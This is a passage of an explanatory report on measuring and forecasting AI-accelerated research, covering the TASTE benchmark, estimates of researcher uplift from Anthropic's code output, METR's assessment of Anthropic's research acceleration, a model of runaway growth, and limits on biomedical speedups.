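Agreement of 53% gives a = 0.62, so a perfect judge would match a typical researcher's first opinion only 62% of the time. Agreement of 77% gives a = 0.87, so the same judge would match the benchmark's answers 87% of the time. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean that it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. These figures are rough because the benchmark deliberately uses answers from the most confident researchers, who may be more accurate than the researchers they were compared with.

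In the 92 clear cases, experienced researchers share a standard that models don't yet meet, so a person still has to choose if the work must meet that standard. For most pairs, there is no evidence of this. When two experts disagree about half the time, a model's disagreement with one of them doesn't show that its judgment is worse. It would be a mistake to count the choice in these pairs towards h just because a person currently makes it.

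Baig and colleagues classified the recorded discussions by the reason for disagreement. About 37% of disagreements came from misreading a proposal, confusing text, ambiguity about the prompt or not knowing earlier research. More careful reading, by people or software, could remove many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on future models, which an experiment might settle. In 21%, researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A better predictor can't settle that kind of disagreement, so someone has to arbitrate by deciding what the organisation wants, though a research director could settle many such cases in advance with a policy.

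*TASTE* also measures agreement with people rather than whether the research succeeds. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. That finding is compatible with the *TASTE* result, because an idea can raise a benchmark score even if safety researchers would not choose to fund it.

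Even if choosing proposals always needed people, it might take little of their time. Each researcher had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, so four researchers would need ten hours. The fellowship whose proposals served as models for the benchmark lasts four months, or about 640 working hours. Ten hours is 1.6% of that, so if choosing proposals were the only work left to people, research could go up to 64 times faster. People probably spent far more time on diagnosing, correcting and checking for Atria Dawn and Agon, but neither project has published the hours.

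## Forecasts of AI-accelerated research

AI companies haven't published how many hours people spend on their research, so forecasters work from the output figures the companies release. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per person per day as before 2025. In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa used this figure to estimate how much more research each person was getting done.

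### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Kwa starts from a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which coding and other work multiply together. If coding took up a share w of research time before AI, code output has risen by a factor of M, and the amount of other work is unchanged, then researcher uplift is

U = M^w

With w = 0.5 and M = 8, uplift is 8^0.5 = 2.83.

This estimate hardly changes with how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. The table gives some of Kwa's results for different elasticities of substitution, σ, assuming researchers divide their time to make the most progress.

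| σ | Speedup on coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers spend less time coding. Producing eight times the code would then require an extremely large coding speedup, which would also free a lot of time for other work. When σ is high, researchers spend most of the week coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel when code output rises by a factor of about e², or 7.4.

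The third column could also be used to measure σ. Kwa finds it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding, and concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5. A time log of the kind Chan and colleagues propose could replace that guess with a measurement.

### Why a strict bottleneck would have capped the code

Amdahl's law gives a lower figure. If researchers spent half their time on other work that AI didn't speed up, they could get at most twice as much done. The code figures are a partial test of this, because a strict bottleneck would limit the amount of code as well as the amount of research.

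Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else, and completes one experiment a week. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend all 40 hours on everything else, which is enough for two experiments. Two experiments need only twice as much code. In general, if w is the share of working time spent coding, code output can't rise by more than a factor of 1/(1 − w), which is 2 when w is 0.5.

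Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so at least one of the assumptions behind that cap is wrong. Kwa rejects the assumption that every piece of research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions.

However, other assumptions could have been wrong instead. The cap would be 8 if coding had taken up 87.5% of research time, or if AI had also made the other work four times as fast. The cap also applies only to code that the research needs. If three-quarters of the new code contributed nothing, useful code only doubled, which a strict bottleneck could just about allow.

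Even if Kwa is right, researchers could repeat an old project at most twice as fast. The 2.83 figure corresponds to what METR calls uplift in value, which allows for a different mix of work.

### How much of the new code counts

Kwa discusses three ways in which the eightfold figure could overstate the gain.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who worked both with and without AI added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. If Anthropic's new code is 1.83 times (roughly the middle of that range) as long as it needs to be, real output rose 4.4-fold. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and then more than tripled in two quarters.

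Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. In a more valuable example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic also says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes probably weren't worth four years of an engineer's time.

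Researchers may also spend more time coding with agents than is most productive, because it can be more fun than the alternatives.

Kwa also tried a version of the model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. Uplift then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, or to between 1.8 and 2.1 if the code is also 1.83 times as long as necessary. The original estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2 if AI made non-coding work 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

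Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush suggests that if the code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, real output rose only about 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Amdahl's law would also allow a 2.5-fold rise if coding had taken up 60% of research time, so under Rush's assumptions the code figures provide little evidence against it.

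### The coding share decides whether research speed doubles

Kwa chose a coding share of 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable. Kwa keeps it fixed throughout the note but says a more thorough analysis should vary it. Since the share is an exponent, adding 0.1 to it raises uplift by about 23%, and subtracting 0.1 lowers uplift by about 19%.

Faster researchers don't speed up research in proportion, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

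research speed = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (compute growth)^0.45

The table applies this formula with compute held constant. The last two columns assume that real code output rose only 4.4-fold.

| Coding share before AI | Uplift with 8 times the code | Research speed | Uplift with 4.4 times the code | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
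| 0.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

If we accept the eightfold figure and the weights in the formula, whether research speed has doubled depends only on the coding share. Doubling requires an uplift of 3.5, and therefore a coding share of at least 0.61. No published measurement is precise enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.61, and making one is now hard because the share describes how people worked before AI. If the code is also padded, even a share of 0.7 isn't enough.

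The weight on labour is just as uncertain. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt also considers weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With a coding share of 0.5 and eight times the code, these weights give research speeds of 1.4 and 2.1 times the baseline.

The coding share may be lower. The Cobb-Douglas fit to GitHub data in the section on forecast errors gave coding a weight of 0.25 in producing software releases, which would give an uplift of 1.7 and a research speed of 1.3 in Kwa's formula. This is only a loose guide, because releasing public software is different work from AI research.

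### Fourfold productivity and "well short of" a doubling

Anthropic's statements in early 2026 seem to contradict each other. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without any AI. But in April, Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling in the overall pace of progress due to AI.

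These statements can both be true because the poll was about people's output, while the doubling refers to progress in AI, which also depends on compute. Greenblatt estimates that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, and that faster researchers speed up only the algorithmic part. The overall pace is then 2/3 × research speed + 1/3.

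| Labour speedup | Where it comes from | Research speed | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess, April 2026 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate, July 2026 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Median in the staff poll | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | Needed for a doubling | 2.5 | 2.0 |

A pace of 1.8 would be uncomfortably close to a doubling, so Greenblatt doubts that the fourfold figure means what it seems to. Anthropic's system card didn't explain what "productivity" meant in the poll. Making every employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, would be worth far more than hiring four times as many people. It would also be worth more than doing this week's tasks four times as fast, since people do some of those tasks only because AI made them easy. Greenblatt thinks well-informed Anthropic staff would put the speedup across all activities closer to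 1.5 than to 4.

Anthropic had also said that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. Taken literally, that means a 40-fold speedup. Greenblatt's formula gives about 5-fold, and his reading of another forecasting group's model gives about 8-fold. He asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it.

Anthropic said in its June article that the poll asked about projects staff would have worked on regardless, which rules out some of the low-value extra tasks. It added that the true uplift in March was probably somewhat lower than 4. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging their own speedup.

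A threshold that counts only AI's contribution can also understate how fast research is moving. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's weights makes research 1.6 times as fast each year even if researchers get no faster. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a doubling.

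### METR's assessment in autumn 2026

By late summer, Anthropic was closer to reporting a doubling. In the public version of its August risk report, it said AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

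METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating the acceleration for itself. It measured how fast the models improve instead of how researchers work, so its estimate doesn't depend on the coding share. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had risen on this index 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

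Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica points out that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

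METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If so, AI alone raised the pace to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the old rate. By Greenblatt's formula, that would require a labour speedup of about 3.8, close to what staff had reported in March. But with a labour weight of 0.7 the required speedup is 2.8, and with 0.3 it is 11. Even a good measurement of the overall pace is therefore weak evidence of how much faster the researchers themselves have become.

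Two other recent figures are easy to mistake for measurements of h. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, covers a statistic from Anthropic's September report on the pace of AI development. Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, rated how far AI had automated each, and weighted them by staff time. Treating the remaining 74% as the human share would give an h of 0.74 and a ceiling of about 1.4. But people may still spend time on tasks that Claude leads, and AI speeds up many tasks that people lead. If the weights reflect current staff time, the figure also gives little weight to tasks that AI has almost entirely taken over.

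OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. If agents did exactly the work people used to do, at the same speed, h would be 1/4.1, or 0.24. Neither condition is likely to hold, because agents can work faster than people, retry failed attempts and do jobs nobody would have done by hand. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

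### A model in which the human-only share shrinks

All these estimates describe a single moment, but a forecast must also account for AI taking over more of the work as it improves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as many tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, better AI shrinks the human-only share of tasks and makes AI workers more efficient at the rest. Both changes speed up research, which improves AI further.

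Let A be the level of AI technology and R the amount of research done. The model has three main equations:

growth of A per unit of time = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

human-only share = A^(−μ)

AI output per unit of compute = c × A^η

Here δ and c are constants that set the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The larger β is, the faster new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The exponent μ measures how strongly better technology shrinks the human-only share, and η measures how strongly it raises efficiency. If μ is 1, for example, doubling A halves the human-only share.

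With unlimited AI labour, a fixed staff could raise research output by at most a factor of

1 / (human-only share)^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0, this reduces to the 1/h ceiling, with the human-only share in place of h. If that share is 0.5, the ceiling is 2 when σ is 0 and 5.9 at Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61.

#### The condition for runaway growth

Runaway growth here means that AI progress keeps accelerating even though the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. It happens only if both of these ratios are above 1:

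efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI needs less and less compute for its own tasks, but research is still limited by how quickly people do theirs. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do more kinds of task, but the fixed supply of compute has to be divided among all of them. In both cases, each improvement is harder to find than the last, and growth eventually slows.

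Tadepalli estimates the ratios from growth rates. Efficiency has been growing at about 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale and research staff at 0.86, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold. The estimate for capability returns is 3.45, well above it.

No one has recorded what share of AI research only people can do, so Tadepalli infers how fast that share is falling from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes 50% of the time. Tadepalli treats every task shorter than the horizon as automated, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. With horizons doubling every 131 days, the human-only share would fall by a factor of about 12 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software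 and the rest to more compute. Software alone would cut the share by a factor of about 3 a year.

The evidence for this very fast decline is thin. The 60% comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli includes all tasks over one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work. Counting a task as automated at a 50% success rate also leaves out the human time needed to find and repair failures.

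#### The parameter nobody has measured

Tadepalli writes that "no estimate of σ exists" for AI and human labour in research. The baseline of 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy. Studies of a related question, how easily computing for experiments can replace researchers, have found answers ranging from not at all to easily. Kwa's lower limit of 0.5 is some evidence that σ isn't close to zero, but it concerns coding and other work done by the same people, and it depends on the eightfold figure.

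| σ | Capability returns, baseline task data | Capability returns, slower automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.61 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.83 | 8.0 | 3.2 |

The last column uses the lower estimate, in which each doubling of the horizon automates 30% of the remaining work. Capability returns stay above 1 at every σ in the table with the baseline data, but whether they do with slower automation depends on σ.

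In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of runaway growth, because the ranges reflect only the spread of published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and σ for only 2%. Published estimates of efficiency progress range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Runaway growth occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

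The model leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could stop an acceleration the model allows. It also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could speed up progress.

### Biomedical research

In biology, some of the waiting has nothing to do with people or computers. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, reviewed reports of AI speeding up parts of research. They chose maximum speedups of 100 for cognitive tasks, such as reading, designing experiments and writing papers, and 25 for physical laboratory work. Cells and animals still take time to grow, so their formula is

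new project time = (time that can shrink ÷ speedup) + time that can't

They apply it to a three-year project. Eight senior researchers they surveyed described real projects that averaged six years, with a slightly larger cognitive share. The table compares the two, assuming that biology fixes a quarter of the physical time in both, as in the three-year example.

| | Three-year example | Experts' average project |
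|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | 24 months | 52 months |
| Physical work that can speed up | 9 months | 15 months |
| Fixed biological time | 3 months | 5 months |
| **Total before AI** | **36 months** | **72 months** |
| **Total at maximum speedup** | **3.6 months** | **6.1 months** |
| **Overall speedup** | **10** | **12** |
| Overall speedup with no fixed time | 50 | 55 |

The split between cognitive and physical work makes little difference. Fixed time matters far more because it makes up 83% of the remaining time, up from 8% of the original three-year project.

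These months of waiting aren't part of h, since nobody has to work while cells grow. But a 100-fold speedup on cognitive tasks assumes that people spend almost no time on them. If people still had to do a tenth of the cognitive work at the old speed, the three-year project would take 6.0 months and the overall speedup would fall from 10 to about 6.

The maximum speedups come from favourable cases, such as software that wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, a task that human editors report takes 10 to 40 hours. Seven of the eight experts thought the assumed speedup was too high for generating hypotheses, and seven thought so for running experiments. The experts found large gains more plausible for paperwork and writing. A project can also spend much of its time waiting for reasons unrelated to biology, such as publication. In studies cited by Hebenstreit and colleagues, peer review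 took 17 weeks, though each reviewer spent only about six hours on a round.

### Will the remaining human work shrink or bind?

AI research doesn't require waiting for cells to grow, so its pace depends more on whether people remain necessary. Anthropic argues that research judgment may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires. It looked at 129 moments when its researchers had made a wrong choice and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how the work turned out rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

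Anthropic chose those moments because the researchers had made mistakes in them, which gave the models an advantage. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Most models also did little better than chance at picking research proposals in *TASTE*.

Anthropic has stronger evidence that AI can do the work between choosing a question and judging the answer. In one safety project, two people closed 23% of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

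Some forecasters expect even the choice of problems to be automated soon. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

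The opposing view is that the tasks AI does worst will increasingly limit the pace of research. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, and planning still accounts for a tiny fraction of its agents' output. At Anthropic, code review is already a bottleneck, and staff produce more ideas than the company can pursue. An automated reviewer may ease the review bottleneck somewhat. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, all of which its engineers had missed. The excess of ideas is harder to automate away, because someone has to decide which ones the company wants.

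The human work that remains can limit the pace of research even as it shrinks. Anthropic describes choosing directions as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that were also its share of the original human time, and everything else took no time, research could become at most 11 to 100 times faster. If AI never got better at choosing directions, research would speed up to that limit and no further. If the human share halved every year, the limit would double every year, even though people remained the bottleneck. Compute could become the bottleneck first, and OpenAI expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.
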